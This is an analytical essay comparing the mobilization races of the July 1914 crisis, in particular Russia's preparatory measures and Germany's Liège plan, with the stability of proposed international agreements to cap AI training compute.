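# Mobilization races, the July 1914 crisis and the stability of AI restraint agreements

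## Mobilization, reconstitution and why preparation can alarm a rival

Mobilization means calling up reservists to bring an army to war strength. In the last days of July 1914 the great powers of continental Europe mobilized one after another, each partly in response to the others, and by 4 August all of them except Italy were at war or about to be. Historians still disagree about how much the mobilizations contributed to the war, but the episode has become the standard example of how preparing for a conflict, even for defensive reasons, can help cause it by frightening a rival and using up the time diplomats need.

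Some researchers propose that the United States, China and other powers agree to stop or cap the development of more capable AI. No such agreement exists. Under one, each party would keep much of what it needed to resume development, and would have to watch the others for signs that they were doing so. Would a government that saw its rival move computing power back to training new models react as German leaders did when Russia called up its reservists in 1914? Most of the terms needed to answer that question come from the study of war.

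### How an army of 1914 got ready to fight

No European power could afford to keep millions of men permanently in barracks. The continental states conscripted young men, trained them for a few years, then sent them home and kept their names on lists. Only the core of the wartime army stayed in uniform. In *Organization*, a handbook on how armies form for war, the British colonel Foster (1911) defined the war army as the peace army with its ranks filled by reserve officers and men.

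Filling up the peacetime army was a very large job. France had about 736,000 men in uniform in peacetime and mobilized some 3.8 million in August 1914. A French infantry regiment grew from about 2,000 men to just over 3,200, after which its depot raised a second regiment from older reservists. Each man had a booklet telling him when to report and how to get there, and he collected his uniform and rifle at the depot. By Foster's figures, a single German army corps at war strength had 41,000 men, 14,000 horses and 2,400 vehicles, and Germany planned to field 23 such corps in its first line. As Seligmann (2019) points out in *Pre-war Military Planning*, nobody can improvise this. It also hurts the economy from the first day, because the men who report to the depots leave their jobs on farms and in factories.

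Mobilization in this strict sense took place at depots all over the country. The railways then carried the mobilized units to their starting positions at the frontier, a stage called concentration. One French army corps needed 117 trains. The French planners had prepared ten lines across the country. The regular corps were due to travel between the fourth and tenth days, and the last territorial divisions and supplies were due in place on the seventeenth. Austria-Hungary worked at a similar pace. Its cavalry had to be ready within five days and its artillery within seven, but according to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, its large formations could begin operations only between the fifteenth and eighteenth days.

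Attacking requires a further decision after mobilization. An army can mobilize, concentrate and then wait at the frontier while diplomats talk. How long it can wait depends on its plans. The German plan left almost no time for waiting because it called for an early strike on the Belgian fortress of Liège, as Stein (2021) explains in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*.

Rivals also moved at different speeds. Austria-Hungary could run 153 trains a day to its deployment zones, while Russia could run 260 or more, and Rauchensteiner reports that Austro-Hungarian railway experts expected their side to fall steadily further behind from the fifteenth day. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, also counted in days when he warned his cabinet that if Germany began preparing and France held back its reservists, France would lose "ten to twelve miles for each day of delay". Van Evera (1984), in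 *The Cult of the Offensive*, collects similar remarks from Austrian, British and German officials, and concludes that most European leaders thought a lead of one to three days would matter.

### The crisis in outline

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy were allies, but Italy stayed neutral in August 1914. France and Russia had been military allies since 1894. Britain leaned toward France and Russia but had not firmly promised to fight. Russia backed Serbia, which had no large army of its own.

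| Date (1914) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | A Bosnian Serb nationalist kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary its support |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum |
| 25–26 July | Austria-Hungary orders mobilization against Serbia; Russia orders preliminary measures |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
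| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only |
| 30 July | Russia orders full mobilization |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop; Austria-Hungary orders full mobilization |
| 1 August | Germany and France order full mobilization; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

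Nearly four weeks passed between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. Britain entered the war twelve days after the ultimatum, over the violation of Belgian neutrality, according to the National Army Museum. The dates of the Russian mobilization orders come from Van Evera.

### What a limit on AI training would leave in place

Training an AI model requires an enormous computation that sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. Using the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per task, and the same chips can often do both. Here, "compute" means the chips, data centers and electricity used for either. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, measured in FLOP.

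Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full restraint agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and they acknowledge that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because these would let developers get more capability from the same number of operations.

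The coalition would find the chips, gather them into monitored facilities and let them keep running existing models. The day after signing, each side would therefore still have the chips, the buildings, the power supply, the weights of the old models and the engineers who trained them. The inspectors' first job under the draft is to tell inference from training, because they cannot do so from the hardware alone.

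The draft counts chips in units of one Nvidia H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak. At half that rate, sixteen H100s, the most the draft would allow outside monitored sites, would take about four years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. A thousand would take about 23 days, and a hundred thousand under six hours. In real training runs, speed does not rise in exact proportion to the number of chips, and passing the limit would not in itself put anyone far ahead, since developers had already passed it by 2025. But a large data center switched from answering users' questions to training could break the limit before the other side had convened a meeting.

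Reconstitution means rebuilding a capability that an agreement has removed or limited. A government might do this without hostile intent, as insurance, because the agreement has lapsed, or because it suspects the other side of cheating. Breakout is a narrower term for an attempt, open or secret, to gain a decisive lead by leaving or violating the agreement. The two can consist of the same acts in their early stages, so the rival government has to judge which one it is seeing within its response window, the time in which a response would still be useful.

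Calling up reservists and moving chips to AI training are both preparatory steps, since each shortens the time needed to gain a capability without yet using it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that even a fully disarmed world would face races to rearm, since states would still know how. The parallel is imperfect because generals in 1914 had a fairly definite idea of what a mobilized army could do in three weeks, while nobody has a comparable idea of what three weeks of AI training would produce.

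### Fear, and the temptation to go first

The alarm that defensive preparations cause is usually explained by the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) describes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The steps a state takes to make itself safer tend to make other states less safe, because states rarely have a purely defensive measure like bars on a window. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that big could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

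Jervis thinks Grey was half right. The German fleet really was an instrument against Britain, but the British tended to miss that their own fleet already held German trade and colonies hostage. So the dilemma can operate between states that have real quarrels, not just between innocent parties who misunderstand each other, and it makes those quarrels worse.

The effect depends heavily on how much a state stands to lose if it trusts a rival and the rival cheats. A state that would still have time to respond need not act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain could wait for an aggressor on the Continent to reveal its intentions and still stop it afterwards. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait, so it reacted to small disturbances that Britain ignored.

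A state without that margin may decide to go first, for two different reasons. Preemption is acting first because the rival seems about to act. Preventive action is acting now because the balance of power looks set to worsen, whether or not the rival plans to act soon. The German General Staff offers clear examples of preventive thinking. According to Stein, its chiefs asked for war in 1875, 1887 and 1905, and the political leadership refused each time.

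Van Evera points out that preemption can take the form of a mobilization as well as an attack. A government may call up its reservists only to avoid being second, without wanting to fight, and still set off events that end in war. Preemptive and preventive motives can also reinforce each other. If one side mobilizes preemptively, the other may see that it has a few days before the balance tips against it and launch a preventive attack.

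In Van Evera's account, the incentive to move first depends on how far a state could mobilize or attack in secret, how much the secret move would change the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio would let it take or hold. These factors behave as if multiplied together, so if secrecy is impossible or a head start changes nothing on the battlefield, going first brings no advantage, however large the other factors are. A situation has crisis stability when neither side would gain by acting first as tension rises.

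An agreement could have crisis stability and still be fragile. Suppose inspectors would catch any illicit training run within the hour, but one party comes to believe that permitted research is slowly favoring the other. That party would have no reason to preempt, but it would have more and more reason to take preventive action.

The evidence that preemption drove events in 1914 is only suggestive. Van Evera concedes that there is little direct testimony and that he has to infer motives from leaders' prior beliefs and circumstances. He also thinks those beliefs were wrong because machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders the advantage, so losing a day did much less harm than the generals supposed. If so, the leaders of 1914 had no need to hurry, but they did because decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel.

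Scholars still disagree about which motive mattered more. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany wanted a preventive war and that France and Russia mobilized only because they expected war within days. Marc Trachtenberg finds preventive thinking in all three governments.

### Four properties to look for

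The hypothesis to test is that a preparatory step is destabilizing when it is visible, ambiguous, hard to reverse, and harmful to the rival if left unanswered.

Van Evera's argument about secrecy concerns the government that is preparing, which is tempted by the prospect of staying hidden. This is consistent with visible preparations alarming a rival. Partly hidden preparation may well be the worst kind, because the rival knows that something has begun but has to guess how far it has gone. Russia's preliminary measures of late July 1914 were an example, since they were meant to be secret but were soon noticed.

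A step is ambiguous if it would make sense both for a government that feared attack and for one that planned to attack. Plainly aggressive preparations also cause alarm, but that alarm is correct, and the danger to peace comes from the intention behind the preparations.

How hard it is to reverse a mobilization depends on how many days it takes to send the reservists home and how exposed the state is while it stands down. But a very easy reversal does little to reassure a rival, because an operator that can switch chips from training back to inference in an afternoon can return them to training the next morning.

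The relevant loss from leaving a step unanswered is the one the rival's leaders expect at the time. Joffre expected to lose ten or twelve miles of territory for each day of delay. Under an AI agreement, the expected loss would depend on the length of the response window and on how valuable the leaders believed a head start in training to be.

It would count against the hypothesis if a rival waited calmly when all four properties were present, or if preparations set off a war when at least one was missing. One confounder is that a government that already wants a war will answer its rival's preparations with force, and so look exactly like a government that the preparations frightened. If Copeland is right, Germany did this in 1914. For every case, one therefore has to ask what the rival would have done if the other side had made no preparations.

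## Russia's mobilization, 24 to 31 July 1914

Russia had the largest army in Europe and the longest distances to move it over. In 1906 German intelligence officers expected Russia to need thirty days to mobilize. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the Russian General Staff calculated that it would take sixteen to eighteen days in 1911 and thirteen to fifteen in 1913. Germany needed twelve days to ready its forces against Russia, and Austria-Hungary sixteen, so by these figures Russia had almost caught up.

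These figures excluded contingents from the Caucasus and Central Asia, which had the furthest to travel and would need up to forty days to arrive. Kazan, the center of one of the first districts to mobilize in 1914, is more than 1,800 kilometers from Warsaw, while the Russian frontier was only about 300 kilometers from Berlin.

Russia's promises to France made slow mobilization a greater disadvantage. A convention of 1892 committed Russia to field at least 700,000 men if Germany and its allies mobilized, and by 1912 Russian planners meant to attack both Germany and Austria-Hungary before Russia had finished mobilizing. Any preparations they could finish before the formal order would let them attack sooner. If most European leaders thought a lead of one to three days mattered, as Van Evera concluded, then starting early without announcing it was a considerable advantage.

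### The ministers' meeting and the preparatory period

According to *The July Crisis* (1914), a statement of 2 August by the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, the Russian government received the text of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia on 24 July, seventeen hours after its delivery in Belgrade. The Council of Ministers met that afternoon and agreed to seek more time for Serbia and to ask the tsar for authority to mobilize four military districts, Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan, if events required it. The ministers left out the districts next to Germany, hoping to put pressure on Austria-Hungary alone. Tsar Nicholas II approved on 25 July, and his government announced that Russia could not "remain indifferent" to the dispute. It later printed the notice in *The Russian Orange Book* (1914), its collection of diplomatic papers.

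Nicholas also put the army into the Period Preparatory to War, starting on 26 July. A commission under General Alexander Lukomsky had drafted the regulation governing this period by May 1912, and Nicholas had approved it on 2 March 1913. The drafters reasoned that a period of diplomatic tension always comes before a war, and they wanted every ministry to know in advance how to use it.

According to 1914-1918-online, the period could begin only after the war, naval and foreign ministers had agreed that war was inevitable, the cabinet had considered their decision and the tsar had confirmed it. If the ministers followed that procedure in July 1914, they had privately given up on peace by the second day of the crisis. The surviving extracts from the regulation suggest a less strict condition, because they tie the start of the period only to the course of diplomatic negotiations. German troops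 captured these extracts during the war, and they appeared in translation in *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* ("Russia's Mobilization for the World War", 1919), a book of German General Staff material compiled to prove that Russia had prepared in secret.

The regulation sorted the measures into two lists. Ministries could pay for those on the first list out of their ordinary budgets. Under these measures, state factories went to full capacity, officers and men returned from leave, and units came back from summer camps to their garrisons. Soldiers due for release stayed in uniform, and military censors started work. The second list contained measures, most of which needed extra money, such as guards for railways in the interior, mines off the naval ports, work on the fortresses, and demolition squads for the frontier railways.

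None of this put the army on a war footing. Units received sealed packets containing their railway schedules for concentration, which they could open only when the order to mobilize came. They could collect their war maps, but had to return them if no such order followed. Most importantly, the general call-up of reservists required a separate decree from the tsar. If the crisis passed, the government could send everyone back to normal duties without much harm.

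Preparation was harder to distinguish from mobilization at the frontier. In border districts on the threatened front, the war ministry could call up reservists for "exercises" and assign them to units much as the mobilization plan did. Cavalry and infantry there could take up the positions from which they would shield the mobilization, but the regulation required them to disguise this as maneuvers. The order of 26 July applied to all of European Russia, including the districts facing Germany. XV Corps in Warsaw told one of its divisions to carry out the measures on both lists at once, calmly and without unnecessary announcements.

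The army also had a diplomatic reason for wanting a stage below mobilization, which would let the government prepare for war while it negotiated. In November 1912 a commission of Russian generals complained that, under the rules then in force, announcing mobilization also meant announcing war.

### Why partial mobilization was unsound

Under the ministers' plan of 24 July, Russia would mobilize thirteen army corps in the four districts. When General Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of the General Staff, asked for the papers that day, his chief adviser on mobilization, General Sergei Dobrorolski, warned him that the staff had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. Dobrorolski described this exchange in a memoir published in 1921, and Frantz summarized his account for German readers soon afterwards in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*.

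Geography was part of the problem. Russian Poland bulged westward between German East Prussia and Austrian Galicia, so the Warsaw military district bordered both enemies. Leaving the district out of the mobilization avoided one provocation to Germany, but left the Russians with no mobilized troops along the northern side of Galicia, where they would have to fight the Austrians. The staff would have had to improvise a whole new deployment in a few days.

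The districts also depended on one another. Many units from Moscow and Kazan were due to assemble in the Warsaw district, which the partial plan kept on a peace footing. Moscow and Kazan also had most of the reservists that units elsewhere needed to reach war strength. An officer running a partial mobilization could send these men to the wrong units or leave them at home. Either way, if the tsar ordered a general mobilization a few days later, men, horses and trains would already be out of place and the timetables would no longer work.

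The generals were mainly worried about having to move from a partial to a general mobilization. In a revised memoir of 1929, Dobrorolski conceded that the army could have mobilized the four districts without delay. He still thought that doing so would have caused a logistical catastrophe if a general mobilization had to follow, and he considered a war against both Germany and Austria-Hungary the most likely outcome.

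The decree that Nicholas signed on 29 July, printed in translation in *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg*, supports him. For some counties in the east and south, it set aside the 1910 mobilization schedule and called up only as many reservists and horses as the units then mobilizing needed. Officials were already rewriting the schedule county by county. By Frantz's account, the staff hoped to have a system by the end of 1914 in which each district could mobilize on its own, which was the kind of mobilization the ministers wanted during the crisis.

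### The order the tsar withdrew

Sazonov stuck to partial mobilization until 28 July because, according to Dobrorolski, he believed it would do some good. That day, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Sazonov told Yanushkevich that a general war was now unavoidable and that the army should not delay. That evening, the staff drew up two decrees, one for partial mobilization and one for general mobilization.

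On the morning of 29 July, Yanushkevich handed Dobrorolski the order for general mobilization, signed by the tsar. Dobrorolski then spent most of the day collecting signatures from ministers. The naval minister, Ivan Grigorovich, could hardly believe what he was reading and said that the fleet was in no state to fight Germany. At about half past nine that evening, the telegraph office was ready to send the order when Yanushkevich telephoned to stop it.

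Nicholas had changed his mind. He had been exchanging telegrams with his cousin, the German emperor Wilhelm II, who was urging him to avoid threatening military measures. Nicholas ordered partial mobilization instead and let Dobrorolski's superiors know that he took full responsibility. The partial mobilization telegram went out at about midnight.

Word of the canceled order had already got out. At some point on 29 July, Yanushkevich had telegraphed Warsaw that 30 July would be the first day of general mobilization. Frantz thinks a similar message explains why the general commanding at Grodno mobilized his corps on 30 July, apparently without authority. Officials in two Polish counties posted mobilization notices on 29 July. At Kalisz, on the German border, officials issued the order at midnight and then withdrew it.

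On 30 July Yanushkevich persuaded Sazonov to try again. He argued that if Russia mobilized only partially, Wilhelm could extract a promise of neutrality from France and then declare war while Russia was unready. By Dobrorolski's account, Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich in the early afternoon with the tsar's consent and told him to give his orders and then "disappear" for the rest of the day, presumably so that Nicholas could not reach him to cancel a second time. The order for general mobilization left the telegraph office just after six that evening, with 31 July as the first day.

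### What Berlin saw

The German army's intelligence section, under Major Walter Nicolai, began watching Russia closely on 25 July. It used agents it called "tension travelers", who crossed the border in a crisis to look around. Trumpener's account of them in *War Premeditated?* (1976) comes from an unpublished history by Gempp, a former officer of the section. Gempp relied partly on colleagues' recollections and private papers because some offices had destroyed their records. One traveler made two round trips to Warsaw and reported numerous troop transports moving from Kiev toward the Austrian border. A special board in Berlin evaluated such messages and wrote a daily summary.

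The compilers of *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* later set out day by day what had reached the General Staff, what it could infer, and what Germany did in response:

| Date | Reports from Russia | Inference in Berlin | German measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Troops return from camps; cadets become officers three weeks early | Serious, but probably no mobilization order | Preparations to dam two rivers |
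| 27 July | Some frontier guards withdraw; martial law in Kovno | Unusual measures certain, mobilization unproven | Railway officials guard lines near the border |
| 28 July | Mines near Riga; infantry guard railways; army takes horses | Mobilization order doubtful | None |
| 29 July | Some frontier guards return; reservists join units in several places | No order yet on the German border, but secret preparations far advanced | Troops return to barracks; leave ends; soldiers guard exposed railways |
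| 30 July | Four districts mobilize; cavalry gathers near the border | Warsaw district about to follow | Some border corps deploy covering troops; work starts on frontier fortresses |
| 31 July, to noon | Red mobilization posters; the ambassador confirms the general order | General mobilization certain | "Imminent danger of war" declared at 1 p.m. |

Earlier intelligence had led the Germans to expect Russia's frontier guards to withdraw only on mobilization. When some guards withdrew on 27 July, apparently in haste and against instructions, the German staff noted it but did not treat it as proof of mobilization. By 29 July guards had returned to several posts, and the staff concluded that no mobilization order had yet gone out on the German border.

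The compilers wanted to show that Germany had waited as long as it safely could, and they left out messages they considered unreliable. The intelligence available at the time was less clear than their account. Trumpener found that the staff's summary of 27 July wrongly treated mobilization orders for Kiev and Odessa as already given. The mistake came mainly from Major Bernhard von Eggeling, the German military attaché in St. Petersburg, and the French attaché there made it too.

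On 26 July the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, gave Eggeling his word of honor that there was no mobilization order and that the army was not calling up reservists or taking horses. Yanushkevich solemnly repeated the assurance at three in the afternoon of 29 July. According to Dobrorolski, the tsar had by then signed the order for general mobilization, and Yanushkevich had passed it on that morning for the ministers' signatures. Eggeling, who had reports of reservists joining their units, told Berlin that he regarded the conversation with Yanushkevich as an attempt to mislead him.

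Officers in Berlin were skeptical when the first news of Russia's general mobilization arrived, but the corps commanders in East and West Prussia were not surprised. On the morning of 30 July, one of them had already sent his vacationing wife a coded telegram warning that the "music" was about to start.

On 31 July, once it had confirmation of Russia's general mobilization, Germany demanded that Russia stop all military measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary. The German ambassador delivered the demand at about midnight, giving Russia twelve hours, until noon on 1 August, to comply. According to Sazonov, Germany would order general mobilization if Russia refused. Under Germany's war plans, this meant attacking almost at once. Russia did not comply. Wilhelm ordered mobilization at five in the afternoon on 1 August, less than two days after the Russian order, and the ambassador delivered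 the declaration of war that evening.

### Secret mobilization or precaution?

The American historian Sean McMeekin argues, in books published in 2011 and 2013, that Russia's preparatory measures were mobilization under another name. A reviewer in the magazine Berfrois quotes his claim that Russia "began secretly mobilizing its armed forces on 25 July", after the ministers had made the decisive choice the day before. On this reading, Sazonov knew that the partial mobilization was unworkable and used it to trick France and especially Britain into believing that Russia was giving Germany no pretext for war. *Causes At War*, a review essay in The Common Reader, describes McMeekin's second book as intended less to excuse Germany than to accuse Russia.

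The German compilers of 1919 had reached much the same conclusion. They claimed that Russia had used the preparatory period as cover to mobilize its entire active army in Europe, with only some of the men and horses still missing. As evidence of earlier preparations, they said Russia had called up 890,000 reservists and militiamen for exercises in 1914, compared with 456,000 in 1911, and had kept those who came in the spring in uniform until war broke out.

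Their own figures for troop movements do not fit this verdict well. Using statements from prisoners of war, they counted the units that left their garrisons for the frontier on each day of the crisis. They found 19 for the seven days from 23 to 29 July, and 53 for 30 and 31 July alone. If most of the army had already been mobilizing in secret, the rise after the orders came would probably have been less abrupt. The compilers also admitted that they did not know whether these units were at war strength when they moved.

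The Russian historian Konstantin Tarasov reviews the arguments on both sides in *Мобилизация как провокация?* ("Mobilization as Provocation?", 2023). Among McMeekin's critics he cites Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning, who found that on 24 and 25 July the Russian authorities neither ordered units toward the border nor moved any there by rail. In their view, the measures included every step to ready the army short of mobilizing it and declaring war. This is a good answer to the claim that secret mobilization began on 25 July, but a weaker one for the next four days, when the regulation was in force.

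Much of the dispute rests on Dobrorolski's memoir, which people have used to argue their side since it first appeared. He wrote it as an émigré in Belgrade after fighting on the losing side in the Russian civil war. It came out in German in 1922 and in French in 1923, and he later complained that newspapers had seized on it for polemics. Frantz, one of its first German readers, was hardly neutral, having analyzed Russia for Nicolai's intelligence section before the war. He accepted Dobrorolski's facts but rejected his belief that Germany and Austria-Hungary wanted war.

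The most quoted sentence in Dobrorolski's memoir concerns the decision of 24 and 25 July for partial mobilization. Tarasov explains that the original phrase was impersonal and fatalistic, roughly that war was by then a foregone conclusion. The French and German translators wrote that war was a decided matter. McMeekin's English version has "already a settled matter", and Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers*, has "already a decided thing". Both English versions suggest that Russian leaders had chosen war, whereas the original could even mean that Germany had. Tarasov also suspects hindsight, since Dobrorolski presents himself as the only soldier who understood from the start that war with Germany was unavoidable.

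The memoir is still valuable for the sequence of orders and the technical objections, where the text of the decree partly confirms it. It is poor evidence of what Sazonov or the tsar intended. Even the revised version needs some caution, because by then Dobrorolski was living and publishing in the Soviet Union.

*Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* also distorts a translation. In November 1912 the generals had wanted to mask military measures with "skilful" diplomatic negotiations. The German text translates this word as "sham", although a footnote gives the Russian words. Even correctly translated, the passage is awkward for anyone defending Russia, because the generals thought it could be useful to complete the concentration before opening hostilities and wanted talks to lull the enemy's fears in the meantime.

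Russia's measures of 26 to 29 July went beyond "precaution" but fell short of "secret mobilization". The army had not called up most of its reservists, and the General Staff in Berlin, which had every reason to look for a mobilization order, mostly concluded that there was none. But much of the regulation served to make a later mobilization faster, which is more than a purely precautionary aim of protecting Russia if attacked. Sazonov used the term even more broadly in his statement of 2 August, describing the general mobilization itself as an extension of "precautionary military measures".

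### The four properties in the Russian case

The preparatory period was visible, highly ambiguous and fairly easy to undo. Berlin learned of some of the measures on the first day. Each day of preparation would speed up a Russian mobilization, so not responding put Germany at a disadvantage, but a small one while most Russian reservists were still at home. Germany responded mildly, and did not order its troops back from their training grounds until the fourth day, three days after Russia had recalled its own.

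The hypothesis predicts this, but Germany may have been patient for another reason. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to look like the aggressor, both to Britain and to German socialists. A government with that aim would have let Russia mobilize first even if it found Russia's preparations frightening.

Partial mobilization was more alarming than Russia intended. Russia told Berlin about it on the evening of 29 July and named Austria-Hungary as the only target. But the four districts covered two thirds of European Russia, by the German compilers' estimate, and the reserve divisions forming around Moscow could later go to either front. Russia chose the plan to reassure Germany, yet it damaged Russia's own timetable and still gave the Germans grounds for suspicion.

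The general mobilization had all four properties. Red posters made it public along the border. Its purpose was ambiguous. Nicholas telegraphed Wilhelm on 31 July that his troops would take no provocative action while talks continued, and he may well have meant it, but the generals of 1912 had recommended waiting in just this way to gain time. Germany expected to lose a great deal by waiting, since its plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready.

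Nicholas was able to cancel general mobilization by telephone at half past nine on 29 July because the telegram ordering it had not gone out. Two days later, he told Wilhelm that stopping was technically impossible. The cancellation, his only real reversal, did little to reassure Berlin, which received only confused reports of mobilization notices appearing in some places and disappearing in others.

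Only limited countermeasures followed the preparatory period, which was easier to undo and less dangerous to ignore, while war followed a step that had all four properties. This order of events fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a German government that had already chosen war and was waiting for Russia to supply the occasion. In the H-Diplo/ISSF (2017) forum, Trachtenberg objects mainly that historians who lean toward the latter view understate how much the Germans were reacting to Russian moves. He also thinks the Russians and the French were deceptive about those moves, and takes this as a sign that they knew the risks.

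## The German and Austro-Hungarian deployment plans

On 31 July, Nicholas II promised that his troops would take no provocative action while talks continued. Most armies of 1914 could keep such a promise, but the German army had no plan for waiting at the frontier. Its mobilization order, which German History in Documents and Images reprints as *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, made 2 August the first day of mobilization, and German troops crossed into Belgium on 4 August, the third day. Under the French timetable, the regular corps did not start for the frontier until the fourth day.

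### Beating France first

Before Alfred von Schlieffen became chief of the German General Staff in 1891, the staff planned to join Austria-Hungary in attacking Russia within thirty days of mobilizing. Lein writes in *A Train Ride to Disaster* that Schlieffen doubted Germany could beat Russia quickly. If Germany had to fight both France and Russia, he wanted to send most of the army against France and leave a small force in the east to hold off the Russians, who would be slow to mobilize. According to German History in Documents and Images, the main army would go through Belgium and the Netherlands to bypass the French border fortresses.

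His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, kept these priorities. Stone's *Moltke-Conrad* (1966) uses a report in the Vienna war archives to show that in November 1912 Moltke told the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff he hoped to beat France in four to five weeks and then send his spare troops east. But Russia now expected to mobilize in about two weeks, so the Austro-Hungarians and a few German divisions would have to face the Russians alone for at least two weeks.

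This explains why even a limited Russian mobilization alarmed Moltke. In a memorandum of 29 July to Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, printed in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) complained that Austria-Hungary had mobilized only eight corps, against Serbia, while Russia was preparing twelve and taking similar measures opposite the German border. He also warned the chancellor that day that Germany's military position was worsening daily, as Van Evera notes.

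People usually call Germany's 1914 plan the Schlieffen plan, after a memorandum that Schlieffen wrote at the end of his career. But according to a University of Liège article on the work of the historian Christophe Bechet, Schlieffen was still considering a war with France alone when he wrote it, which seemed plausible because Japan had just defeated Russia. The military historian Terence Zuber writes that retired officers began claiming in 1920 that the memorandum had been a nearly infallible war plan, which Moltke, who had died in 1916, had failed to understand. Much of the evidence about what the German army could have done in 1914 comes from officers who wrote in the 1920s and had reputations to protect.

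### Liège

The forts at Liège and Namur controlled the roads and railways of the Meuse valley. Schlieffen planned to go through the Netherlands as well because he thought he could not fit a large enough force through Belgium alone. Moltke left the Dutch neutral. Stone explains that he thought Germany would need them as an outlet for its trade. The two armies on the German right therefore had to pass through a narrow strip of Belgium south of the Dutch border, and Liège, with its ring of twelve forts, stood in the middle of it.

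Moltke wrote before the war that the advance through Belgium would hardly be possible without Liège. The city was a railway junction, and the Germans needed its bridges and tunnels intact. In passages that Van Evera quotes, Moltke insisted on surprise and said the attack could work only if it came at once, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts. The Belgians could start digging as soon as they saw Germany mobilize, so the attack had to follow mobilization within days.

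The Second Army would assemble a reinforced corps to open the roads and railways. The First Army would then follow the Second through the gap, according to *August 3, 1914*, part of an online day-by-day history of the German campaign. The rest of the German army was not due to advance until these two armies had deployed around Liège. Most of Germany's troops could therefore have waited at the frontier for several days, much as the French could. The reinforced corps could not wait, and its attack on a neutral country would start the war in the west regardless of what the diplomats were doing.

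The attack did not go to plan. *August 4, 1914*, from the same history, recounts that the infantry were supposed to be across the Meuse on 5 August, but the Belgians had blown up a bridge on their route, and the equipment for a new one arrived only that afternoon. The Germans took the city on 7 August, but their first attempt on the forts failed. Van Evera points out that Liège still fell in time for the advance into France. However, the Belgians had not properly prepared their defenses when the Germans arrived and might have held out longer with another week, so the outcome does not necessarily show that the Germans had more time than Moltke thought.

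According to *August 3, 1914*, only the German General Staff knew that the plan existed, and it took particular care to keep it from Wilhelm II, who liked to gossip. *Weapons and Warfare* reports that Erich Ludendorff, who had run the staff's deployment section, also described the plan as a closely guarded secret. He said he got his post with the Second Army in 1914 because he was familiar with the plan.

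The German constitution gave Wilhelm the power to declare war, subject to the approval of the Federal Council, the upper house of the legislature. Hamilton and Herwig (2004), in *Decisions for War, 1914–1917*, estimate that five to ten people in each great power made the decision to fight. Wilhelm, who headed the German group, signed the mobilization order without knowing that it left him about three days before German troops had to attack.

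### Wilhelm asks for the other front

On the evening of 1 August, shortly after Wilhelm signed the order, a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London. It seemed to say that Britain would guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm was delighted. According to HistoryNet, he told Moltke that they could now fight Russia alone and simply march the whole army east.

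The first line of the army he wanted to turn around had 23 corps. By Foster's figures for a single corps, that comes to about 940,000 men and 320,000 horses, not counting reserve formations. A passage by the historian Barbara Tuchman, reprinted in Chicago Boyz (2018), puts the number of trains at 11,000, timed to pass given points at ten-minute intervals. At that rate, a single railway line would carry 144 trains a day and take 76 days to carry them all. The planners therefore had to use many lines at once and make sure that trains from all over Germany did not meet at the same junctions.

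Moltke told Wilhelm that the army could not be redirected east. Such arrangements took the staff a year, and an army sent without them would arrive as "a disorganized mob of armed men" with no supplies. Wilhelm replied bitterly, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer." Moltke's uncle, also called Helmuth von Moltke, had led the Prussian army to victory over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

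Wilhelm then wrote to King George V that for "technical reasons" he could no longer countermand the mobilization. In the text in Weapons and Warfare, he added that if Britain guaranteed French neutrality, he would not attack France and would use his troops elsewhere. He apparently thought the army could complete its move to the western frontier, stop there and then go east. But Britain had made no offer. George's reply cleared up the misunderstanding that night, and the move west continued.

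Until April 1913 the General Staff prepared a second deployment plan each year, which would have let Moltke send most of the army against Russia. It then stopped updating the plan, largely because its officers no longer believed that France would stay out of a war between Germany and Russia. Their reasoning was reasonable, since France and Russia were allies and an army massed in the east would have left western Germany exposed. But it meant that in August 1914 Germany had timetables only for sending most of the army west.

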